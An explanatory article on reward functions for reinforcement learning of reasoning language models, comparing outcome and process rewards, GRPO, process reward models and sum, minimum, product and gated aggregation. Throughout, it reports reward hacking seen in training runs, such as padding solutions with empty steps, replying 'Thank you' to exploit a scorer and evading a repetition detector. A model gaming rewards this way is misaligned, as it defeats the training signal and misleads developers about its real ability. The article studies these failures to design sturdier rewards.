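# Gated and multiplicative reward functions in reinforcement learning for reasoning tasks

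## How reasoning models are rewarded in training

In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores a model's behaviour, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a language model that solves problems by writing out its reasoning, the score can depend on the final answer, the steps leading to it, or both. A reward function can add these parts together, but it can also gate or multiply them. A gated reward function counts one of the parts only when a condition holds, for example only when the answer is right. A multiplicative reward function multiplies the parts, so a zero in any of them makes the whole reward zero.

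Most research on such reward functions deals with problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics exercises and coding tasks. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, gave this kind of training its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the predictions serve as the reward. The Tulu 3 team kept that training objective but replaced the second model with a verification function, which gives a correct answer a fixed positive reward and any other answer 0. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as now a standard part of training language models.

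The verifier is the program or judge that decides whether a final answer is correct. It compares mathematics answers with stored ones, runs tests on code, and runs a proof checker on formal proofs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds database lookups for factual questions and the final result for games.

### The training loop

Suppose a school buys 7 boxes of 12 pens, keeps 15 for its office, and divides the rest equally among 3 classes. One class then loses 5 pens. How many pens does that class have left? The solution takes four steps: 7 × 12 = 84, 84 − 15 = 69, 69 ÷ 3 = 23, and 23 − 5 = 18.

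During training the model writes several attempts at the same problem. They differ because the model draws each token (a word or a piece of a word) partly at random. The verifier gives each attempt a 1 or a 0. Then, as *ReSyn* (2026) describes the loop, an update to the model's parameters raises the likelihood of the attempts that earned a reward and lowers the likelihood of the incorrect ones. The model never needs to see a worked solution. Suppose it produces these four attempts:

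| Attempt | Working | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 7 × 12 = 84; 84 − 15 = 69; 69 ÷ 3 = 23; 23 − 5 = 18 | 18 | 1 | +1 |
| Near miss | 7 × 12 = 84; 84 − 15 = 69; 69 ÷ 3 = 23; 23 − 5 = 17 | 17 | 0 | −1 |
| Nonsense | 7 + 12 + 15 + 3 + 5 = 42 | 42 | 0 | −1 |
| Lucky guess | 15 + 3 = 18 | 18 | 1 | +1 |

The last column holds the advantage, the signed number by which training makes an attempt more or less likely. The values follow from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and applied to a model of 7 billion parameters. All the attempts at one problem form a group. If the $G$ attempts in a group have rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

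$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so correct answers get +1 and wrong ones get −1.

Each attempt is compared only with other attempts at the same problem because problems differ in difficulty. Bista (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that a reward of 0.6 may be excellent for a hard theorem and poor for easy arithmetic. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of enlarging the advantages on problems where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. If one attempt out of 16 is right, its advantage is about +3.9, and each of the others gets about −0.26. If all 16 earn the same reward, every advantage is zero.

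GRPO is popular, but Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research*, a newsletter review of the field, stresses how closely it resembles related algorithms. GRPO derives from Proximal Policy Optimization, an older algorithm that relies on a separate estimate of the expected reward, and replaces that estimate with the group's average reward.

The Chinese company DeepSeek ran this loop at large scale to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and training ran for 10,400 steps. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reward depended on the answer's correctness and the response's format, but not on whether the reasoning was sound.

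### What an outcome reward misses

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer, program or patch is correct. DeepSeek's result shows how much a model can improve with this reward alone. But an outcome reward does not measure two things, and the pen problem involves both.

The near miss, which has three correct steps and an error in the last subtraction (23 − 5 = 17), gets an advantage of −1. So does the nonsense attempt, which adds up every number in the question. In the basic form of GRPO, every token of an attempt receives the same advantage, so the near miss pushes the model away from the correct step 7 × 12 = 84 as hard as it pushes it away from the error. The full solution in this group contains the same three correct steps with an advantage of +1, which roughly cancels the push against them. Training reinforces good steps on balance only because, over many attempts, they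 appear more often in successes than in failures.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps of an attempt deserve credit or blame for its result. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the subject, describes the uniform advantage as a crude approximation that still works for shorter attempts. It is crude because a single reward of 1 or 0 at the end of a long attempt carries very little information about any one token. An attempt at a grade-school problem runs to about 500 tokens, while one at a hard competition problem can exceed 30,000.

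Partial credit, meaning reward for an attempt whose final answer is wrong, would distinguish attempts with a small mistake from those that make no sense. Verifiers that match answers by rule cannot give partial credit, and *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) lists this as one reason they provide a limited learning signal. For coding tasks, however, Bista describes a reward equal to the share of tests that a program passes, so a program with one bug can still earn most of the reward.

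The lucky guess, by contrast, adds two unrelated numbers, gets 18, and earns as much as the full solution. Since a wrong answer earns no less than a missing one, a model that is unsure does best to guess. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) lists this incentive as a key limitation of the method. Some developers deal with this through their choice of problems. The Kimi k1.5 team, quoted by Interconnects, removed multiple-choice, true/false and proof-based questions from the reasoning model's training set because a model could get them right through incorrect reasoning.

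It is less clear how much this matters beyond toy examples. Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with outcome rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured two properties of its written reasoning before and after training. They tested whether the answer depended on the reasoning by cutting the reasoning short at successive points and checking how much the model's probability for its answer changed. They tested whether the reasoning was complete enough to follow by giving it to a second model, with the answer removed, and checking whether that model reached the same answer with and without the question. The first measure fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and the second on 17, even though training improved accuracy overall. On tasks where both measures ended low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well.

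However, on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, both measures reliably went up. The finding therefore seems to apply mainly to puzzles that a small model can learn to solve without writing anything out, and is less informative about long competition problems. Yu and colleagues also found that adding rewards for the two properties to the outcome reward improved the reasoning and maintained accuracy, which suggests that reward design can close the gap.

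Verifiers also make mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models two kinds of error, rejecting a correct answer and accepting an incorrect one. A verifier can reject a correct answer because its format is unexpected. Wrongful acceptance is more worrying because a model can learn to exploit it during training. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing better at the intended task. A typical example is a program that passes a thin set of tests without meeting the specification. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats reward hacking as the only way a verifiable reward can fail, which overlooks the rejection of correct answers.

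### What a process reward adds

A process reward scores the quality or correctness of the intermediate steps. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares it to a teacher who points to the line where the logic went wrong. A perfect scorer would give the four steps of the near miss 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the single step of the lucky guess 0.

*DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO that uses such marks. It normalises the step scores across the whole group, again by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and each token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. The four attempts at the pen problem contain ten steps, of which seven are correct, so a correct step has a normalised score of +0.65 and an incorrect one −1.53. The near miss now gets these advantages:

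| Step of the near miss | Score | Advantage of its tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 12 = 84 | 1 | +0.44 |
| 84 − 15 = 69 | 1 | −0.22 |
| 69 ÷ 3 = 23 | 1 | −0.87 |
| 23 − 5 = 17 | 0 | −1.53 |

The mistaken step receives most of the penalty, and the lucky guess drops from +1 to −1.53. The credit is still inexact. The second and third steps are correct but get negative values because their sums include the later error.

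DeepSeekMath reports that the process-reward version did better than the outcome-reward version on two benchmarks, using a model with 1.3 billion parameters. This is modest evidence because the model was small and both versions took their rewards from trained models, so the experiment did not compare a process reward with an exact verifier.

The larger difficulty is getting the step scores. A final answer can be checked against a stored one, but there is usually no answer key for the individual steps of a solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to train a process reward model (PRM), which scores each reasoning step. When they used the PRM to pick the best of many solutions to each problem in a test set, the chosen answer was right 78.2% of the time. On recent science and mathematics exams, the figure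 was 72.9%, against 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers. They used the PRM only to choose among finished solutions, and deliberately did not train the solving model against it. A scorer that ranks solutions well can still become unreliable once a model is trained to raise its scores.

*DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20% of the labels in the Lightman dataset are wrong, despite careful annotation. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) compared process reward model (PRM) scores with the correctness of final answers and found that they matched reasonably well on a standard mathematics benchmark. They matched much less well on harder problems, where a training signal is most needed, and many correct solutions received low scores. Bista warns that if a PRM rewards steps that merely look plausible, the model being trained may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

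*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the general objection that a PRM brings back, at the level of the step, the kind of learned judge that a model could game and that verifiable rewards had removed. It proposes checking steps by program instead, which works where a step has a formal specification, as a call to a typed function does. Steps in ordinary written reasoning rarely have one. DeepSeek left learned reward models for both outcomes and steps out of the reasoning part of its training, because it had observed reward hacking with them in large-scale training and wanted to avoid spending resources on retraining them.

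### Putting the two signals together

A designer who does not want to give up either signal has to turn them into a single reward $R$. Let $o$ be the outcome reward (1 or 0), $p$ a process score between 0 and 1 for the whole attempt, and $w$ a positive weight that the designer chooses. There are three basic ways to combine them:

- Add: $R = o + w\,p$
- Gate: $R = o + w\,p$ if $o = 1$, and $R = 0$ otherwise
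- Multiply: $R = o \times p$

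## Scoring the intermediate steps and turning the scores into one number

All three formulas need a single process score $p$, but most scorers mark each step separately, so a designer has to choose where the marks come from and how to combine them into one number. The designer first has to decide whether to reward steps at all, since DeepSeek trained a strong reasoning model without doing so.

### Whether to reward steps at all

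Early evidence on step scores was discouraging. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used Proximal Policy Optimization to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. With a reward for correct answers alone, its accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from 24.9% to 30.6%. Adding a learned score for the whole solution made no difference, probably because an exact check of the answer was already available. Adding a PRM's step scores cut accuracy to 11.2% after one pass through the training problems.

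The model had learned to write many correct but unnecessary steps. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which the PRM scored above 0.9, and later wrote steps that contained a single word or an emoji. The rewards for this attempt added up to 146.42, whereas a correct answer was worth 5 in these training runs.

Normalising the step scores, as *DeepSeekMath* does, only delayed the damage. Accuracy was 29.7% after two passes and 12.4% after five.

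A few months later, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, reported much better results with a method called PRIME. They argued that a fixed scorer becomes unreliable because the model's writing drifts away from the text on which the scorer learned, so the scorer has to keep learning during training. Step labels are too expensive to collect for that purpose. PRIME therefore uses an implicit PRM, a design from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) that learns only from whether final answers are right. The scorer is itself a language model, and the reward for token $y_t$ is

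$$r(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi_\phi$ is the probability the scorer assigns to the token, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a fixed reference model, and $\beta$ is a constant. Training adjusts the scorer so that the sum of these rewards is high for correct attempts and low for incorrect ones. This gives each token its own reward without anyone having to label the steps.

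Cui and colleagues started from a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. During training, PRIME reached the same outcome reward as training on outcome rewards alone in 40% of the steps, which they report as 2.5 times the sample efficiency, and its final outcome reward was 6.9% higher. On seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, PRIME averaged 41.0% after 240 steps, against 36.9% for outcome rewards alone. Each PRIME step takes more computation because it also updates a second model, the scorer. These continual updates seem to matter, because a fixed scorer became less accurate at distinguishing right attempts from wrong ones as training went on, while the updated scorer became more accurate.

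Later comparisons make the advantage look smaller. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) tested the published PRIME model on five mathematics benchmarks, where it averaged 48.9%. The paper's own model, trained from the same base with a verifier and no step rewards, averaged 48.3%. The two models had different training data, so this is not a controlled test, but it suggests that a well-run outcome reward can close most of the gap. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey, concludes that PRMs often beat outcome-level scorers at choosing among finished solutions, but that their advantage is "less clear in online RL". Outcome rewards sometimes do better there, and noisy step scores can lead to severe reward hacking.

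Step rewards are therefore best treated as an optional addition to a verifier. They can speed up training, and some experiments described below also show better final accuracy. However, summing the scores of a fixed PRM has repeatedly failed.

### Where the scores come from

For some problems the designer knows which intermediate answers to expect. In the pen problem these are 84, 69 and 23, and a program can check whether they appear. But a model can write down the expected values without deriving them. The check also penalises valid alternatives. For example, a solver could divide both the 84 pens and the 15 office pens by 3, then subtract 5 from 28 to get 23, without ever computing 69.

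A rule can instead check some property of each step, such as whether its arithmetic is right. Such a rule would accept both the nonsense attempt at the pen problem, because 7 + 12 + 15 + 3 + 5 does equal 42, and the lucky guess, because 15 + 3 does equal 18. Cheng and colleagues had a similar problem with a rule against repetition. In one run, training collapsed within five updates because of long, highly repetitive responses that still ended in the right answer. They tried giving such responses no reward, using a function that measured repeated passages, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways the function did not detect.

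A trained PRM can judge steps for which no rule exists, but it also learns any faults in its labels. Hand labelling is expensive, so many developers estimate the labels by having a model continue from each step. Gao and colleagues sampled eight continuations per step and labelled the step correct if any of them reached the right answer. A wrong step can pass this test if the model corrects the mistake later. Estimating labels this way takes about ten times as many samples as scoring whole responses, according to Cui and colleagues. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) notes that using the estimates directly as rewards, without training a PRM on them, gives less opportunity for reward hacking.

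Other PRMs are trained without ground-truth step labels. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes FreePRM, which generates provisional step labels from the correctness of the final answer. Used without correction, such labels repeat the mistakes of an outcome reward, because they mark flawed steps as correct when the final answer happens to be right and sound steps as incorrect when a later error makes it wrong.

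A PRM that does well on tests can still be exploited. Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM whose average score was the highest yet reported on ProcessBench, which tests whether a scorer can find the first error in a solution. Yet when they used it as the only reward, the model eventually answered mathematics problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The PRM scored each step using only the text up to that point, so it could not detect that no solution would follow.

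A language-model judge can write a critique before giving its score. Liu and colleagues report that such judges are slower than PRMs that output only a number but typically outperform them, at least at choosing among finished solutions. They also report that a judge's accuracy is closely related to its underlying model's ability to solve problems. A judge is therefore likely to be weakest on problems it could not solve itself, where it may accept a fluent but wrong derivation. Cheng and colleagues suggest judges as a remedy for the "Thank you" responses but did not test this.

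### Sums, minimums and products

Suppose a scorer gives 0.95 to every step that looks fine and 0.10 to the mistaken subtraction in the near miss. The table compares four attempts at the pen problem. One pads the near miss with six empty steps, such as restating the question, and another spreads the correct solution over 20 steps.

| Attempt | Steps | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
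| Full solution | 4 | 3.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Near miss | 4 | 2.95 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Near miss with six empty steps | 10 | 8.65 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Full solution in 20 steps | 20 | 19.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.36 |

When the step scores are summed, the padded near miss, whose answer is wrong, earns more than twice as much as the full solution. Gao and colleagues observed this failure. Even steps that their PRM scored at only 0.12 or 0.13 increased the total.

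They proposed two corrections. The first, Clip, replaces each score $p_t$ with

$$\min(p_t - \eta,\ 0)$$

where $\eta$ is a threshold. If $\eta$ is 0.9, a step scored 0.95 earns nothing and the mistaken subtraction costs 0.8, so empty steps can no longer add anything. The other correction, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the score of the next step. These differences cancel when added up, so the total is just the score of the first step, however many steps follow. Delta gives the last step no process reward because the verifier already judges the answer.

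The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 30.6% on MATH with the answer-only reward, 30.3% with Clip, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with both. Together, the corrections removed the harm but improved on the answer-only reward by only 0.8 percentage points. Gao and colleagues also tested the combination on five other models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and it improved on the answer-only reward in nearly every measure. For the strongest model, however, training raised accuracy only from 83.30% to 83.38% when the model always chose its most likely token.

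Taking the mean can still reward length. In the table, the empty steps raise the near miss from 0.74 to 0.87 because they dilute the error. Gao and colleagues tested length normalisation and a fixed penalty per step on artificial solutions. Under both methods, a solution that repeated its last sentence often enough could still rank above the original.

A minimum gives the same score to the near miss with and without padding, which removes the incentive to add steps. But it depends entirely on one score, so an attempt with one serious error gets the same reward as an attempt with five, and a single mistaken low score gives a correct solution a low reward. The risk of such a mistake grows with the number of steps. If a scorer wrongly marks down 5% of correct steps, independently of one another, the chance that it marks down at least one step in a correct solution is 23% for five steps and 64%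 for 20.

Multiplying the step scores makes each step a gate on the reward. When every score is 0 or 1, the product equals the minimum, because one failed step makes the whole reward zero. When scores fall in between, each step lets through a fraction of the reward. Five steps scored at 0.95 give a reward of 0.77, and 20 give 0.36. Adding a step therefore never raises the reward, whether the step is padding or part of a carefully written solution.

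This is partly a fault of the scorer. If a model splits five steps into 20 smaller ones without changing the argument, each small step should be less likely to contain an error, and the scorer would have to give each one about 0.987 to keep the product at 0.77. A scorer that gives 0.95 to anything acceptable will push the model towards fewer and longer steps, which makes the step scores less informative. Cheng and colleagues observed a model that learned to write its entire solution as a single step, though for a different reason. One way of computing the comparison baseline penalised responses with many steps.

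Taking the $n$th root of a product of $n$ scores removes the penalty on length but rewards padding again. Adding the empty steps would raise the near miss's score from 0.54 to 0.76.

### Crediting the worst step

A minimum gives one number for the whole attempt, but training also requires a measure of how much credit each step deserves. PURE, the method in *Stop Summation*, assigns this credit by changing the return, the total reward that counts towards a given step. The return is usually the sum of the rewards for that step and all later ones, as in *DeepSeekMath*, sometimes with less weight on more distant rewards. *Stop Summation* identifies this sum as the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs.

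PURE first finds the worst step, $w$, in an attempt with scores $r_1, \dots, r_n$. The return of step $t$ is then

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

The worst step and every step before it receive the worst score. The earlier steps share it because the model produced the worst step as a continuation of them. Later steps receive zero because they cannot change the minimum score.

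Suppose an attempt at the pen problem makes its mistake in the second step, and the scorer gives wrong steps negative scores, as PURE's does in a published example. The scores here are made up:

| Step | Score | Return under a sum | Return under PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 12 = 84 | +0.9 | +1.4 | −0.8 |
| 84 − 15 = 66 | −0.8 | +0.5 | −0.8 |
| 66 ÷ 3 = 22 | +0.7 | +1.3 | 0 |
| 22 − 5 = 17 | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0 |

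Under a sum, the mistaken step has a positive return because two acceptable steps follow it. Training then subtracts a baseline computed from other attempts, but the return it starts from is still misleading. PURE penalizes both the mistake and the step before it, even though that earlier step, 7 × 12 = 84, is correct. A designer who wants to credit the correct opening of a failed attempt needs another rule.

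Cheng and colleagues did not have to rewrite the training code to get this effect. They transformed each score before the usual summation:

$$r_t^* = \frac{e^{-r_t/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_t$$

The fraction is a weight, and the lowest score gets the largest weight. As the constant $T$ approaches zero, the worst step keeps its full score and the others become zero, so the transformed scores sum to the return defined above. The experiments used $T = 0.1$. In the example, the transformed scores are −0.8 for the second step and almost zero for the rest.

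They trained three models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. The PRM had learned from the step labels of Lightman and colleagues. In the combined version, a verifier checked answers on only a tenth of the problems, and the PRM supplied the rest of the signal. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
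|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.5 | 38.6 | 39.5 |
| Verifier only | 40.6 | 43.8 | 48.3 |
| PURE, PRM only | 40.3 | 45.6 | 49.3 |
| PURE, PRM with some verified answers | 43.3 | 47.6 | 53.3 |

With the usual sum, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average score had fallen to around 30%, below its starting point. The runs being compared used the same PRM, so this is good evidence that the aggregation rule matters. The runs with step rewards also reached the same accuracy as the verifier-only run on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, in about 30% as many training steps.

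The comparison with the verifier needs more caution. The figures come from the best saved version of each model, so they don't show any later collapse. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the combined reward leads the verifier by 5 points on average, but 4.5 of these come from a single benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy was 82.5% with the combined reward and 60.0% with the verifier. The 3.8-point lead on Qwen2.5-7B is smaller but more convincing, because four of the five benchmarks contribute to it.

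PURE also did not eliminate reward hacking. With the PRM as the only reward, the Qwen2.5-Math-7B run broke down around step 270, and all the other PRM-only runs had the same problem. The "Thank you" responses come from these runs. Taking the minimum cannot help when every step of an empty response scores high. Adding a small number of verified answers kept training stable. Summation therefore explains why training failed so early, but it is only part of the cause.

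### Conditional Reward Modeling

PURE leaves the scorer alone and changes what happens to its scores. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, changed the scorer so that its outputs can be multiplied. In their method, Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), the scorer estimates when an attempt first enters a wrong state, meaning a point from which it no longer reaches the correct answer. Let $h(t)$ be the probability that this happens at step $t$, given that it has not happened before. The probability that the attempt is still sound after step $t$ is then

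$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \bigl(1 - h(k)\bigr)$$

At the last step, $T$, the product $S(T)$ is the estimated probability that the final answer is correct. The reward for each step is the logarithm of its factor:

$$r_t = \log\bigl(1 - h(t)\bigr)$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the step rewards add up to $\log S(T)$. Each step gets its own share of the final estimate, and ordinary training code can do the addition. If $h$ is 0.05 at each of four steps, each reward is about −0.05 and $S(T)$ is 0.81. If $h$ is 0.90 at the last step instead, that step's reward is −2.30 and $S(T)$ falls to 0.09. No reward can be positive, so a model cannot gain anything by adding steps, as with Clip.

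The scorer learns from solutions labelled with whether the final answer is correct and where the first error occurs. Training raises $S(T)$ for correct solutions. For incorrect ones, it lowers $S(T)$ and raises the estimated probability of an error at the labelled step. Zhang and colleagues used the scorer to choose the best of 128 solutions to each problem in MATH500. The chosen answer was correct 38.2% of the time when the scorer was trained without error locations, 47.6% with locations for a tenth of the data, and 56.6% with locations for all of it. This makes sense because many different sequences of $h(t)$ multiply to the same $S(T)$, so the final answer alone doesn't determine which step was wrong. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* found that step labels did not improve its implicit PRM, so the need for them appears to depend on the form of the scorer.

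For the reinforcement-learning experiments, Zhang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used 57,000 problems. The last column of the table averages their published scores on six mathematics benchmarks. All figures are percentages:

| Reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 71.6 | 10.0 | 36.9 |
| PURE, PRM only | 76.0 | 26.6 | 42.2 |
| CRM only | 77.8 | 43.3 | 48.5 |
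| Verifier only | 76.2 | 30.0 | 43.7 |
| PURE with verifier | 82.4 | 23.3 | 46.7 |
| CRM with verifier | 80.4 | 33.3 | 49.7 |

CRM alone did better than the verifier alone, without using any correct answers to the training problems. Building its scorer did require labelled answers from another dataset. With the ordinary PRM, rewards rose quickly while accuracy fell and responses became increasingly repetitive. This did not happen with CRM during the reported training.

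Some of the differences are too small to support a ranking. The AIME has 30 questions a year, so 43.3% means 13 correct answers, and CRM apparently got three fewer right with the verifier added. Using the same base model, Cheng and colleagues also reported 81.8% on MATH500 for PURE without a verifier, which is higher than CRM's 77.8%. The result therefore depends on the PRM's training data and on other settings. The table also does not show whether a product is better than a minimum, because CRM and PURE use different scorers.

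Zhang and colleagues justify the reward with potential-based reward shaping, an older result in reinforcement learning. It shows that adding the change in some measure of progress to an existing reward does not alter which behaviour is best under that reward. Here the measure of progress is $\log S(t)$. However, when CRM is used alone, there is no existing reward for the guarantee to apply to. The model is then trained only to raise $\log S(T)$, which is a learned estimate and can be wrong.

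### When a product is a probability

CRM's product follows the chain rule of probability. The chance that every step is right equals the chance that the first is right, times the chance that the second is right given that the first is, and so on. The steps do not have to be independent, but each factor has to be conditional on the earlier steps being right. Each factor also has to be calibrated, so that about 95% of the steps that receive 0.95 are right.

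Many step scores are defined, as in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the problem and all the steps so far. Such a score already takes every earlier step into account, so multiplying the scores counts the same risk several times. If the chance of success rises from 0.6 to 0.7, 0.9 and finally 1.0, the product is 0.38, although the answer is certain to be right. The last score is the appropriate one for the whole attempt. Dividing each score by the one before it gives a separate factor for each step.

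The implicit rewards in PRIME are logarithms of ratios, not probabilities. They can be negative, and the scorer learns from their sum, so they should be added rather than multiplied, which would be meaningless. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) uses the same kind of reward for agents, models that act over several turns. There, the difference between the summed step rewards of two attempts determines how likely one is to be preferred to the other.

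The scores from an ordinary PRM are better suited to multiplication. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a PRM's output as the probability that a step is valid given the problem and the earlier steps, but adds that a valid step need not be on the right path. Even if these probabilities are perfectly calibrated, their product is only the probability that all the steps are valid. For example, an attempt might consist of the calculation 7 × 12 = 84 and the observation that 84 is even. Both steps are valid, but the attempt ends without an answer.

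Conversely, Cui and colleagues point out that an incorrect step can help by ruling out an approach. A model that tries an idea, finds the mistake and starts again may reach the right answer, but the abandoned step will bring both the product and the minimum of the validity scores close to zero. This is a serious limitation for long attempts, in which models often check and revise their own work.

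CRM avoids this by counting only errors from which the attempt does not recover. As a result, $S(T)$ no longer measures whether the reasoning is sound, and can at best be the probability of a correct answer. By definition, an attempt with a correct final answer never entered a wrong state, so the lucky guess at the pen problem counts as flawless, and training the scorer on it raises $S(T)$ for similar attempts.

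Calibration also becomes harder as attempts get longer. Over 100 steps, a score of 0.99 per step gives a product of 0.37, while 0.95 gives 0.006, so an error of 0.04 in each score changes the reward about sixtyfold. The falling accuracy of the fixed scorer in the PRIME experiments suggests that a scorer that is well calibrated at the start of training may not stay that way.

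## Choosing between adding, gating and multiplying

Once a designer has a single process score, the formula determines how much good working can count relative to a right answer. Here $c$ now stands for the outcome reward, 1 or 0, and $p$ for the process score as before. Consider four attempts at the same problem. A and B both reach the right answer, A with good working ($p = 0.9$) and B with poor working ($p = 0.4$). C has good working ($p = 0.9$) but reaches a wrong answer because of a slip at the end, like the near miss in the pen problem. D is wrong from the start ($p = 0.2$).

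| Reward | A (right, 0.9) | B (right, 0.4) | C (wrong, 0.9) | D (wrong, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only: $c$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal sum: $0.5c + 0.5p$ | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Process-heavy sum: $0.3c + 0.7p$ | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Pure product: $cp$ | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate with a floor: $c(0.6 + 0.4p)$ | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the gate defined earlier, with $w = 2/3$ and the reward rescaled to a maximum of 1. The floor of 0.6 is the reward for a correct answer with a process score of 0.

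The pure product is the same kind of reward with a floor of 0. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, a 2026 paper on response length, shows that multiplying and gating are equivalent when the outcome is either 0 or 1. They differ only when the outcome can take intermediate values, such as the share of tests a program passes. With a yes-or-no verifier, the designer therefore chooses between a sum and a gate and, for a gate, decides how high to set the floor.

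### When a sum ranks a wrong answer first

The process-heavy sum gives C 0.63 and B 0.58, so a wrong answer earns more than a right one. To find out which weights allow this, write the sum as $w_c c + w_p p$. The lowest reward a correct attempt can get is $w_c$, when $p = 0$. The highest reward a wrong attempt can get is $w_p$, when $p = 1$. Every correct attempt therefore outranks every wrong one exactly when

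$$w_c > w_p$$

If the weights add up to 1, the process weight has to be below 0.5 for every right answer to score higher than every wrong one. At exactly 0.5, a perfectly argued wrong answer can tie with a badly argued right one.

The condition is looser if the scores don't span their full range. C's process score is only 0.5 higher than B's, so C outranks B only when the process weight exceeds two thirds. But a designer can't assume the gap will stay small, because the model may learn during training to raise the scores of its wrong answers.

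Jamwal and Bhat (2026), in *Structured Q&A Reasoning for Language Models*, a student project at Stanford, worked out the condition for a reward with more parts. A correct answer earned 1, valid formatting added 0.1, and penalties for length and structure could take away up to 0.2. A language-model judge then added its score, between −1 and 1, times a weight $\lambda$. The worst correct attempt in a valid format earns $0.9 - \lambda$, and the best wrong attempt earns $0.1 + \lambda$. Correct attempts stay on top if

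$$0.9 - \lambda > 0.1 + \lambda, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \lambda < 0.4$$

The limit is below 0.5 partly because the judge's score spans two points instead of one, which doubles its possible effect.

The same check is useful for rewards with many small bonuses. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) lists its reward components for three datasets. For grade-school mathematics, a correct answer is worth 2.0, and the other five components total 1.7. For coding, passing all the tests is worth 1.0, and the other components total 2.1, including 1.0 for nontrivial code. If the trainer adds these up, a failing program can earn 2.1. A passing program must parse, which adds 0.5 and brings its reward to at least 1.5, but it could still rank below the failing one.

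### What a gate guarantees

A gate with a positive floor ensures that a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one. Even if the model learns to get a perfect process score for nonsense, a wrong answer still earns 0. The pure product gives a weaker guarantee, because a correct answer with a process score of $p = 0$ also earns 0.

Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H²R*, used a gate with the same weights as the last row of the table. They trained models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on 105 mathematics problems, and a language-model judge rated the reasoning from 1 to 5. A correct response with judge score $q$ earned

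$$0.6 + 0.4 \times \min\left(1, \frac{q}{4}\right)$$

and a wrong response earned 0. Since the judge's lowest score is 1, the lowest reward for a correct response is actually 0.7.

They added the gate because the judge's scores depended more on fluent structure than on logical validity. Most of the problems ended by asking for a proof of a stated claim, so a model could write invalid steps and then copy the claim as its conclusion. In a run without a gate, 34.2% of wrong responses received a judge score of 3 or more, and an additive reward would have given those responses credit.

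*StructReward* (2026), a method for problems that combine text and images, applies a similar gate to only part of its reward. It compares the model's steps with a reference solution and counts the matches only if the final answer is right. A bonus of 0.10 for correct formatting stays outside the gate, so a wrong answer can still earn it, but a correct answer always scores higher because it earns at least 0.25.

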